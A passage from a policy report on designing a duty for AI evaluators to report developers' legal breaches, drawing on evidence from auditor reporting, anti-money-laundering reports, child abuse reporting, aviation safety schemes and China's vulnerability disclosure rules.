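The reports that auditors made were useful. By 2003 the SEC had taken action against eight of the 29 companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction. Leaving out the open investigations, 8 of 19 reports led to action, a far higher share than the share of tips to the SEC's whistleblower programme that earn an award. Action against a company and an award to a whistleblower are different outcomes, but the comparison suggests that a high threshold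 for reporting produces a few good reports, which would suit an AI regulator with a small staff.

A duty that is hard to trigger may also leave many violations unreported. In one year around that time, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases, and about 23% of them, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Auditors were then sending it about seven section 10A reports a year. Some of the other cases must have involved fraud that the auditor never noticed, or problems too small to report.

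The number of reports has stayed low. In a paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), the SEC explained that it had let its official approval to collect the reports expire in 2021 because it received fewer than ten a year, too few to need approval.

Little is known about what happened to the later reports. The accounting writer Francine (2012) asked the SEC how many it had received from 2007 to 2011, a period that included the financial crisis. The SEC refused to release the reports because it treats them as confidential investigative records. She also asked how many actions it had brought in those years against auditors who failed to report, and it found no records of any. There may have been none, or the SEC may have kept poor records. In 2003 it was developing a computer system to track the reports, but eight years later it told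 Francine that the system still wasn't in place.

One action from that period concerned Satyam, an Indian technology company that had falsified its accounts. In April 2011 the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies, sanctioned five Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network. The auditors had a duty under section 10A but had not exposed the fraud. The SEC accused them of failing to carry out procedures that could have detected it, not of knowing about it and keeping quiet. Francine thought the regulators had been too willing to believe the auditors had not known about the fraud.

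The Satyam case shows why section 10A begins by requiring auditors to look for illegal acts. It is hard to prove that an auditor knew about a fraud, but her files can show that she never carried out a basic check. A similar duty would make it harder for an AI evaluator to protect herself by not looking.

### Why there are so few reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, told GAO that the most likely reason was that companies usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. On this view, the duty works well without auditors having to report to the SEC, because a finance director who knows the auditor may soon have to do so has a strong reason to correct the accounts.

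Critics suspect that auditors avoid conclusions that would oblige them to report, because their clients pay them. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the GAO reports, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2003). He also quoted a Fortune article that blamed auditors' conflicts of interest.

We can't settle this disagreement by counting reports, since there would be none whether the duty was a perfect deterrent or everybody ignored it. It would help to know how often auditors warn audit committees about illegal acts and what the companies do next, but section 10A doesn't require anyone to collect that information.

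Some evidence supports the critics. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, or about one for every four reports it had received. Six had ended in settlements, five with suspensions of one to ten years and one with a financial penalty. The count leaves out any auditors who failed to report and weren't caught. SEC staff had also told GAO in 2000 that the explanations for auditors not reporting ranged from managers fixing problems to auditors deciding that they didn't have to report.

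The number of reports also rose, from about one and a half a year before December 1999 to almost seven a year afterwards. The SEC brought its first actions against auditors who had not reported in October 2000, so fear of punishment may have encouraged others to report. But Enron and other large frauds came to light in the same period, and auditors may simply have had more to report.

Both explanations are probably right about different companies. If a subsidiary has underpaid its taxes, a competent board will want to fix the problem, and the auditor loses nothing by raising it. But if the chief executive is behind a fraud, the auditor risks losing the client. She can avoid reporting the fraud by deciding that an illegal act is unlikely to have occurred, that it isn't material or that the company's response is good enough. It would be hard to prove afterwards that she made any of these decisions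 in bad faith. Frauds led from the top are also the ones that a regulator most needs to hear about.

Lawmakers have tried to weaken the influence of fees. In the United States, the client's audit committee hires and pays the audit firm, so managers don't choose who checks their work. The firm can't sell the client most kinds of consulting, and a new lead partner must take over after five years. In the EU, a firm can usually audit the same client for at most ten years. If a client provides more than 15% of an EU auditor's fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays that high, the committee must decide whether the auditor can continue for up to two more years.

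The 15% rule would be difficult to apply in AI. An evaluation organisation that relied on fees would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below the limit, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A rule about fees also wouldn't reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access.

American companies also have to disclose when they change auditors. When GAO wrote its 2003 report, a company had five business days to disclose that its auditor had resigned or been dismissed. It also had to disclose any disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit in the past two years. SEC staff read these notices for signs that an auditor should have made a section 10A report. They received about 2,800 notices in fiscal 2002, roughly half of them because Arthur Andersen had stopped practising before the SEC.

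A similar rule in AI would make it riskier for a developer to drop an evaluator for finding too much. It would also be easy to follow, because the developer would only have to disclose that the two had stopped working together and whether they had disagreed.

### The attempt to widen the duty

Under the PCAOB's current standard, auditors have to look for breaches of laws that directly affect the accounts, such as tax law. Breaches of safety or environmental law usually affect the accounts only indirectly, through fines. According to the standard, an auditor might not find out about these breaches unless the client tells her or she sees evidence of a government investigation.

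In June 2023 the PCAOB (2023) proposed to widen this duty. Auditors would have had to identify the laws whose breach could materially affect the accounts, and evaluate any sign of a breach, with specialist help if necessary. An auditor of a chemicals manufacturer, for example, would probably have had to consider its pollution permits as well as its taxes. Auditors would also have had to tell management and the audit committee as soon as they learned that a breach might have occurred, and then report the results of their evaluation. The proposal would not have required any new reports to the SEC.

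The Center for Audit Quality supported modernising the standard but objected to most of the proposal:

- Companies themselves don't have to list every law that applies to them, yet auditors would in effect have had to do so.
- Auditors aren't lawyers, and judging whether a client had broken an environmental law could even count as practising law without a licence.
- The work would have turned an audit of accounts into an investigation of legal compliance, taking time away from the accounts.
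- The PCAOB hadn't estimated the costs, which might be substantial, or shown that there would be benefits.

Two of the PCAOB's board members dissented. One, Duane DesParte, worried that a series of new rules was changing the role of auditors without a full assessment of the costs. The Center for Audit Quality suggested milder changes, such as questioning compliance officers and reading a client's correspondence with the regulators most important to its business.

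The objection about expertise is fair and also applies to AI evaluators. The objection about scope is much weaker for AI, because the future auditors in Illinois will check compliance with one section of one Act, whereas a chemicals manufacturer has to follow thousands of rules.

Audit firms, the Center for Audit Quality and the US Chamber of Commerce campaigned against the proposal, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* (NOCLAR stands for non-compliance with laws and regulations). The PCAOB announced in November 2024 that it would take no further action on it that year (Ho, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*, 2024). Its new leaders then abandoned nearly all the rules their predecessors had been working on (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026).

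But in June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public whether to return to the idea (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). By November the project was active again, though staff are still planning the work. PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes it as a "scalable, risk-based approach" that may bring the standard into line with section 10A. If an established profession can spend more than three years delaying a wider duty to warn its own clients, a duty for AI auditors to report to the state may also meet strong resistance.

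### What AI auditing lacks

Lawmakers could copy parts of these rules into an AI law without waiting for AI auditing to mature as a profession. A developer's board could have one business day to notify the regulator of an auditor's finding, and if it didn't, the auditor would have to. The American ban on private lawsuits and the European exception to confidentiality could also apply to AI auditors from the start.

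The trigger in section 10A would be harder to copy because it relies on settled standards. Accountants have long experience of deciding what is material to a set of accounts, and they have a standard report to depart from. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI as "nascent". They propose a standard structure for audit reports and four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

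According to the paper, current practice reaches the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. An auditor at that level would struggle to conclude that an illegal act was likely if the developer denied it. She could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. A duty triggered by reasonable suspicion, as in Article 7, or by a short list of obvious breaches would probably suit today's AI auditors better.

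The penalties in finance also depend on licensing. An accountant suspended from practising before the SEC loses an important part of her livelihood, but an AI evaluator has no licence to lose. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers of certification, which would give evaluators a licence. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

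Someone also has to check the auditors. EU authorities can inspect an audit firm's offices and copy its files, and the firm must keep its records of suspected irregularities for at least five years. This makes it much riskier for an auditor to write down a suspicion and then ignore it. Nobody inspects AI evaluators in this way. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

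Such a body wouldn't necessarily be strict. The SEC and the PCAOB together brought 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and total financial penalties fell by about two-thirds. *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) links the decline to changes of leadership at both agencies.

Financial auditors also have influence because public companies need an audit. If an auditor threatens to resign or to qualify its opinion, investors will want to know why. An AI developer can release a model without an auditor's signature, and even the Illinois audits don't have to happen before release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep their auditors.

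Finally, section 10A rests on the assumption that a company can correct a problem before it does much harm. An audit usually ends before the company publishes its accounts, so a company that removes fake sales in time may never mislead investors with them. But an AI developer that released a model in February without a biosecurity test could run the test in October, after its auditor complained, and call that timely remedial action. Under a rule like section 10A, the regulator might then never learn that the public had used an untested model for eight months.

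## Banks, child protection and air safety: how a duty changes what gets reported

American auditors send the SEC fewer than ten reports of illegal acts a year. American banks and other financial firms sent the government 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2025. Both groups must report on clients who pay them, but an auditor's duty to tell the SEC begins only after she has reached several conclusions, while a bank's begins with a suspicion. A duty for AI evaluators could produce too few reports or too many.

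### Suspicious activity reports

Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction involves money laundering. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which makes them available to investigators. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. The cash rule is easy to follow, but a criminal with $50,000 can dodge it by making six smaller deposits. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) explains that regulators left the word "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that criminals couldn't stay just below a fixed line.

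According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, or about 13,000 a day. In 2004 there were fewer than 700,000. Some of the growth since the 1990s came from extending the duty to other businesses, such as casinos.

It is hard to tell what share of the reports investigators use. FinCEN gives the share of investigations that draw on reports, which is a different thing:

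- The FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to suspicious activity or cash reports. The figure was 47.6% for organised drug crime and 15.1% for international terrorism.
- Among new criminal investigations at the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, 11.7% began with a report of this kind, usually a suspicious activity report.

These figures show that some reports are very useful, but a small number of good reports among millions could produce the same figures. Across the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4% of the total, named someone the FBI was investigating. The number was similar two years earlier, at 21,927, according to RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024).

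The true share must be higher than 0.4%, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may become useful years later. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of the database users who responded called the information valuable. But people who search a database are more likely to value it, and FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Takáts built a mathematical model to explain how more reports can leave investigators with less information. It has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may or may not be money laundering:

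1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal about the transaction.
2. If it has monitored, it decides whether to report, which also costs money.
3. The government sees only whether the bank reported. It doesn't see the bank's signal. It then decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

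Suppose the bank has monitored a transaction and seen nothing suspicious. It still can't be certain that the transaction is innocent, so it will report anyway if

*q* × *I* × *F* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that such a transaction is laundering after all, *I* is the chance that investigators would uncover it without a report, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of reporting. A fine above *c* / (*q* × *I*) therefore makes the bank report everything.

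The fine also has to be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile, which requires at least

(*p* × *c* + *m*) / (*s* × *I*)

Here *m* is the cost of monitoring, *p* is the chance that a transaction looks suspicious, and *s* is the chance that it both looks suspicious and is laundering. If the fine is low enough, the bank doesn't monitor.

When the fine is between the two limits, the bank reports only what looks suspicious, and investigators can concentrate on those transactions. Above the upper limit, investigators learn nothing from a report because every transaction has one. The chance of a successful prosecution falls to what it would be with no monitoring. Society is worse off than with no fine, since the bank has also paid for useless monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls once rates get too high.

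If reporting costs banks far less than monitoring, the upper limit on the fine drops below the lower limit, and no fine gives the right result. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a bank that doesn't report will be more likely to pay the fine.

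He compared the model with American data. Fines for laundering offences of all kinds rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks increasingly thought it safest to report "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

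The data fit the model but don't prove it. Takáts had only about eight years of national totals, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The decline in prosecutions also began before FinCEN issued its first fine for failing to report.

Better evidence from Italy points the other way. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records of inspections and of the quantity and quality of each bank's reports. They compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks sent more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports.

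Both findings could be right. In Takáts's model, pressure improves reporting up to a limit, and Italian banks may not have reached it. An inspection can also show a bank's staff what to look for, which a bigger fine doesn't do. A regulator that wants better reports from AI evaluators might therefore do well to review their working papers before raising penalties.

### Child protection

Lawmakers who want more reports can also extend the duty to more people. Every American state requires teachers, doctors, police officers and other professionals who work with children to report suspected abuse. By 2015, 18 states and Puerto Rico required everyone else to report it too.

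*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) examined whether this universal duty helps to find abused children. It used fiscal 2013 records of 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse and no other maltreatment, from 43 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Fifteen of these 45 places had a universal duty. A report counted as confirmed if the authorities found enough evidence to conclude, or at least suspect, that the child was a victim.

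| | No universal duty | Universal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports from relatives, neighbours and other non-professionals | 14% | 20% |
| Share of all reports that the authorities confirmed | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Chance of confirmation for a non-professional's report, after adjusting for the child's and family's circumstances | 1 in 8 | Less than 1 in 15 |

Neither the number of reports per child nor the number of confirmed victims differed significantly between the two groups of states. A universal duty seems to have brought in more reports from people who weren't sure what they had seen, without helping the authorities find more abused children.

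The comparison has several weaknesses, which Ho and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It covers a single year, so it can't show what happened when a state changed its law. States also differ greatly in how they confirm reports. Missouri confirmed 71% of its reports and New Hampshire under 2%, which can't be due to the quality of the reports alone. States with a universal duty also confirmed a smaller share of reports from professionals, who had the same duty everywhere. Perhaps extra reports left investigators with less time for each case, but these states may instead have been stricter about confirming all reports.

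Pennsylvania widened its reporting rules after a major sexual abuse scandal, so its figures can be compared before and after the change. The news organisation ProPublica found that the number of children investigated as possible victims of sexual abuse rose from 29,766 in 2010–2014 to 42,366 in 2015–2019. The number of confirmed victims barely changed, from 10,410 to 10,399. This is consistent with the new rules producing mostly weak reports, although confirmed cases might have fallen without them.

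Other research is less discouraging. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) used national data for 2019 on every kind of maltreatment and found no overall relationship between a universal duty and the likelihood that investigators would confirm a report. For *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* (2018), Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues asked people in Canada about maltreatment in childhood and whether child protection services had become involved. Contact with the services increased as provinces introduced reporting laws, particularly for severe and frequent maltreatment. The researchers couldn't tell whether this had improved the children's lives.

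None of these studies settles whether professionals should have a duty to report. Every American state already imposes one, so researchers have no state without it to compare. A systematic search of research published up to November 2015 found no trial, cohort study or case–control study of whether mandatory reporting benefits children. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a later review of five decades of research, still calls it unclear whether anyone has produced causal evidence on how these policies affect reporting.

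The 2015 search found 42 interview studies with a total of 1,088 professionals in 12 countries, described in 44 articles. Professionals found it hard to recognise less obvious forms of maltreatment, and many preferred to wait for physical evidence such as bruises, although the law often required them to report a suspicion. Thirty-two of the articles described bad experiences with reporting, and six described good ones. In 13 articles, professionals described harm to children, such as abuse that got worse after a report.

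These counts don't show how common such harm is. An article counts as negative if one of its interviewees had a bad experience, and many of the researchers had set out to learn why professionals hesitate. But the interviews help explain why some people keep quiet even when silence is illegal. A doctor who expects her report to make things worse has a reason to decide that she doesn't really suspect anything.

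Doctors also depend on the families they report. In an American survey of paediatricians, 40% said they had lost patients after reporting suspected abuse, and 2% said they had been sued for malpractice. Losing a client would hurt an AI evaluator more, because it has only a handful of possible clients, while a paediatrician has hundreds of other patients.

People may also interpret a legal trigger differently. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in the United States, who have a duty to report, with doctors in Germany, who don't. It concluded that inconsistencies in doctors' own thresholds for suspicion affected reporting more than the law did. If paediatricians can't apply "reasonable suspicion" consistently after decades of practice, evaluators would surely struggle with it. A list of examples, such as a missing test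 or an altered log, would probably help them more than a carefully chosen adjective like "reasonable".

The evidence on universal duties is most relevant to people who test public chatbots in their spare time. Like a neighbour who hears shouting through a wall, they see only part of what is happening. Requiring them to report suspected breaches would probably produce many reports that a regulator couldn't confirm. Hired auditors and embedded evaluators are more like the doctors and teachers, since they have some training and can see more.

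### Air safety

Aviation authorities get many reports without relying mainly on fining people who stay silent. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report any situation they think compromised safety, including ones they caused themselves.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA asked for this arrangement because it recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the body that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA generally can't use the reports to discipline anyone.

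A report can also protect its author if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, strays into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA the next day. If the FAA sees the error on radar, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't impose a penalty. As NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains, there are conditions:

- The violation was an honest mistake.
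- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to do the job.
- The FAA hasn't found that the person broke the rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they noticed it or should have.

The system received about 400 reports a month when it began in the 1970s. In 2023 it received 106,087 by NASA's count, or about 8,800 a month, which brought the total to more than two million. The yearly number had fallen to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded most aircraft. By 2017 NASA had issued more than 6,350 safety alerts based on the reports, about one for every 230 received.

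We can't tell from these numbers whether flying is getting safer or more dangerous. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, warns against drawing statistical conclusions from how often people report something. A pilot who fears a penalty has a strong reason to report, while one who just saw something odd may not bother. Nor can we conclude that immunity caused the growth in reports, since air traffic has grown and filing has become easier.

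EU Regulation 376/2014 requires people who work in aviation to report the kinds of occurrence on an official list, lets them report others voluntarily, and protects those who report. It is based on "just culture", which means not punishing front-line staff for acts or decisions that are reasonable given their experience and training. Under Article 16, which the UK has kept in its own law, a reporter loses protection for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second exception applies only if the failure caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

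The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that reports had become more numerous and more complete. It also found that organisations had trouble putting just culture into practice. Each employer must write its own rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and a pilot who doesn't trust those rules may keep quiet, whatever protections the regulation contains.

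These schemes mostly protect people who report their own mistakes. An AI evaluator would be reporting somebody else's, so immunity for her own conduct would seldom help her much, but immunity for the developer might help it a lot. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer forgot a promised safety test. If the developer could avoid a fine by reporting the omission itself within ten days, it would have less reason to resent her or to shut out the next evaluator. Rules like the EU's or the FAA's would not protect a developer that had skipped the test deliberately, and deliberate breaches are the ones regulators most need outsiders to report. Laws like AIR21 cover aviation workers who report their employers' violations, but a worker can complain to the Labor Department only after the employer has retaliated.

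### An invented example of fines and reports

The following numbers are invented. Suppose AI evaluators make 200 odd findings in a year, and each finding may or may not turn out to be a real breach:

- 10 findings have a 50% chance of being a breach.
- 40 have a 10% chance.
- 150 have a 1% chance.

On average, 10.5 of the 200 findings are real breaches (5 + 4 + 1.5). Reporting a finding costs an evaluator $500 of her time. She pays a fine if she doesn't report a finding that turns out to be a breach, so she reports when the chance of a breach multiplied by the fine is more than $500.

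With a fine of $100,000, even a 1% chance of a breach costs her $1,000 on average, so she reports everything. With a fine of $2,500, a 10% chance costs her $250 on average, so she reports only the ten strongest findings. The last column of the table assumes the regulator has time to check 20 reports and picks them at random because they all look alike.

| Fine for silence | Reports | Real breaches among them | Real breaches missed | Breaches found by checking 20 reports |
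|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| $100,000 | 200 | 10.5 | 0 | About 1 |

The regulator with time for 20 reports finds the most breaches with the smallest fine, although more than half the breaches are never reported to it. If it could check 50 reports, it would find nine breaches with the $10,000 fine, five with the smallest fine and fewer than three with the $100,000 fine. The $100,000 fine is best only if the regulator can check nearly every report. Lawmakers should therefore decide how many staff the regulator will have before they set the fine.

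A precise trigger could also help limit unnecessary reports. If the law required reports only of findings with at least a 10% chance of being a breach, evaluators would send 50 reports under any fine above $5,000. But this works only if they trust the regulator to apply the 10% threshold fairly afterwards. Once a breach has come to light, a 1% suspicion can look like an obvious warning, so an evaluator facing a $100,000 fine might report even her weakest findings to be safe. A large fine therefore works better with a trigger that is easy to verify, such as having seen a document showing that a required test never took place. A small fine would be safer for a trigger based on suspicion.

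Letting evaluators explain their reports would help even more. Over-reporting is so harmful in the example because the reports all look alike, and Takáts similarly assumes that a bank can't convey everything it knows in a short form. That assumption is realistic with 4.8 million reports a year. But 200 reports from evaluators could each include the evidence and an estimate of how likely a breach is. The regulator could then start with the ten strongest, and the $100,000 fine would do much less damage.

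The example also leaves out several things that could change the results:

- **Detection.** It assumes that every breach eventually comes to light, along with the evaluator's silence. If only one in ten did, a $100,000 fine would have the same effect as a $10,000 one.
- **Retaliation.** If reporting cost an evaluator $20,000 in lost work, a $100,000 fine would produce only the ten strongest reports, and a $2,500 fine would produce none. Takáts wants reporting to cost something, but retaliation is a poor substitute for his fee, because it is likely to be worst when the breach is serious.
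- **Severity.** The 150 weakest findings contain only 1.5 breaches. If one of them could be a missing test on a model that helps people make biological weapons, checking all 150 might be worthwhile.
- **Conscience.** Some evaluators would report a serious breach without any fine, and some would refuse to send in a report they considered worthless.

Fixing the number of findings at 200 may leave out the most important effect, which is that evaluators could avoid fines by noticing less. Takáts's bank can't avoid fines this way, because it is fined for unreported laundering whether or not it was monitoring. Applying that rule to evaluators would make them liable for breaches they never saw, which could drive many of them out of the work. Compulsory checks like those in section 10A would be a milder remedy, at least for evaluators with enough access to carry them out.

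## Security research: reporting rules, legal threats and safe harbours

A duty to report could reduce the number of breaches of the law that experts find, if it leads them to look less closely or choose other work. Computer security offers a partial test, because in 2021 China introduced a reporting rule that affected one of the world's most productive groups of security researchers. These researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Having a vulnerability usually breaks no law, but the researchers face similar questions about whom to tell and what might happen to them afterwards.

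### China's two-day deadline

The Chinese rules took effect on 1 September 2021. They require a company to report a vulnerability in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. A company that refuses to correct a breach of the rules, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). Those amounts may be out of date, since China expanded enforcement of its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. The two-day deadline still appears in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide.

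The rules only encourage independent researchers to report to the ministry, but they restrict what researchers may do with a finding:

- They may not publish a vulnerability before the product's provider has dealt with it. If earlier publication seems necessary, they must assess the matter with the provider and leave publication to the authorities.
- They may not publish tools made for exploiting vulnerabilities, or deliberately exaggerate the danger.
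- They may not publish during major national events without the Ministry of Public Security's approval.
- They may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's provider.

A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American browser can therefore email the company that makes it, but she can't ask a colleague in Berlin to check her work. If the company does business in China, it then has two days to tell the ministry. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out that her finding reaches the government even if she never reports it herself.

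### The Log4j case

The best-known penalty for late reporting involved Log4j, free software that many products use to record what they do. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, about a flaw that let attackers take control of computers. The flaw became public on 9 December, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*.

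On 22 December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry had heard about the flaw from a third party rather than the company, and would reassess the partnership in six months, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), which relied on state-backed Chinese media. Alibaba Cloud responded that it hadn't at first realised how severe the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance.

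Chen had followed normal practice in computer security, and the rules expressly allow researchers to report flaws to a foreign provider. It is less clear whether his employer had to tell the ministry. *Apache Log4j bug* (Shen), another article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, reported that the rules only encourage companies to report flaws in other people's software. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty more broadly, as covering products that a company uses. The ministry didn't publish its decision. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Atlantic Council study, cites an anonymous source who said the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in its contract with Alibaba Cloud than on the new rules.

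Other Chinese companies could have concluded that telling the vendor first was risky, even though they couldn't be sure which rule Alibaba had broken. An AI law that was vague about who must report would give evaluators' employers the same reason to worry.

### Whether Chinese researchers disclosed less

Scott and colleagues checked whether five technology companies credited fewer vulnerabilities to Chinese organisations after July 2020, when a draft law first revealed the reporting requirement, after July 2021, when China published the rules, or after September 2021, when they took effect. Apple and VMware showed no significant change. F5 had never credited an identifiable Chinese organisation, and Red Hat's numbers had already dropped in 2017.

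Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations for reporting vulnerabilities fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. A statistical model based on earlier trends and on reports from elsewhere predicted about 27 a month, so the average was about 61% lower than expected. The reporting rules probably weren't the main cause, because almost all of the drop came from one company, Qihoo 360, which the US government had placed under trade restrictions on 5 June. Qihoo 360 had earned 691 of the 1,090 earlier Chinese credits, but only 11 afterwards. Vulnerabilities that Microsoft didn't credit to any known country rose by a similar amount for about five months, so some of the company's findings may still have appeared without its name.

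This is the best measurement available, and it is evidence against an immediate collapse. It can't rule out a slower effect, because the study appeared only a year after the rules came into force and companies can take months to publish a vulnerability.

Cary and Del Rosso found a much larger change in a database run by China's national cyber emergency centre. From 2018 to 2020 the centre published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year in industrial control systems, the technology that runs factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. Its publications on other products also fell significantly. Cary and Del Rosso infer that manufacturers weren't getting researchers' reports from the ministry. The centre may have been waiting for patches, as the rules require, but if the ministry had passed the reports on, the vulnerabilities should have appeared once the manufacturers fixed them. The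 experience of at least one foreign manufacturer supports their inference. It submitted its own vulnerabilities to the ministry, heard nothing about flaws that others had found in its products, and received far fewer reports from China than before.

Chinese researchers may still have found as many flaws as before. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, runs another database whose partner companies must submit vulnerabilities every year. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that the partners employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. Some partners may not meet the requirements, but the figures suggest that plenty of research continued and that much of it went to the state.

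Newer evidence is mixed. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) describes a continuing decline in disclosures from Chinese institutions and infers that the state is keeping more vulnerabilities for its own use, but it gives no counts of disclosures. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that after April 2026 Chinese technology companies published more of their own vulnerabilities and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. It doesn't look as if researchers are pulling back, but Mosk studied the release of an AI model, not the 2021 rules, and the figures cover Chinese products rather than Chinese researchers.

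Mosk's main results are more useful for predicting how researchers react when one kind of work becomes less attractive. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Independent researchers, who are paid for valid reports, now had to compete with it. Those who had previously worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to stay active. Researchers may react differently to legal risk than to competition. Still, if a duty to report covered only some developers' models, researchers might well switch to other developers' models before giving up altogether.

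### Why an early report can be dangerous

Suppose a researcher finds a sequence of prompts that makes a public model give expert help with a nerve agent, and the developer needs three weeks to fix the problem. If the law makes her send the prompts to a regulator within two days, then for most of those three weeks officials will hold working instructions for misusing a model they can't fix themselves. A government database of many such reports would also be a much more valuable target for theft than a single researcher's laptop.

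Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bounties for security research, warned that if the United States and its allies copied China's vulnerability disclosure rules, they would build an "unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for adversaries to steal, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

The government that receives the reports may also want to use them. China's industry ministry has to share what it receives with the national cyber emergency centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. In 2017, before the two-day rule, Recorded Future compared the service's vulnerability database with its American counterpart. The Chinese database was first to publish 43% of vulnerabilities overall, but only 3% of those that hackers linked to the Chinese state had exploited. The obvious explanation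 is that the service delayed publishing vulnerabilities that were useful for hacking. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

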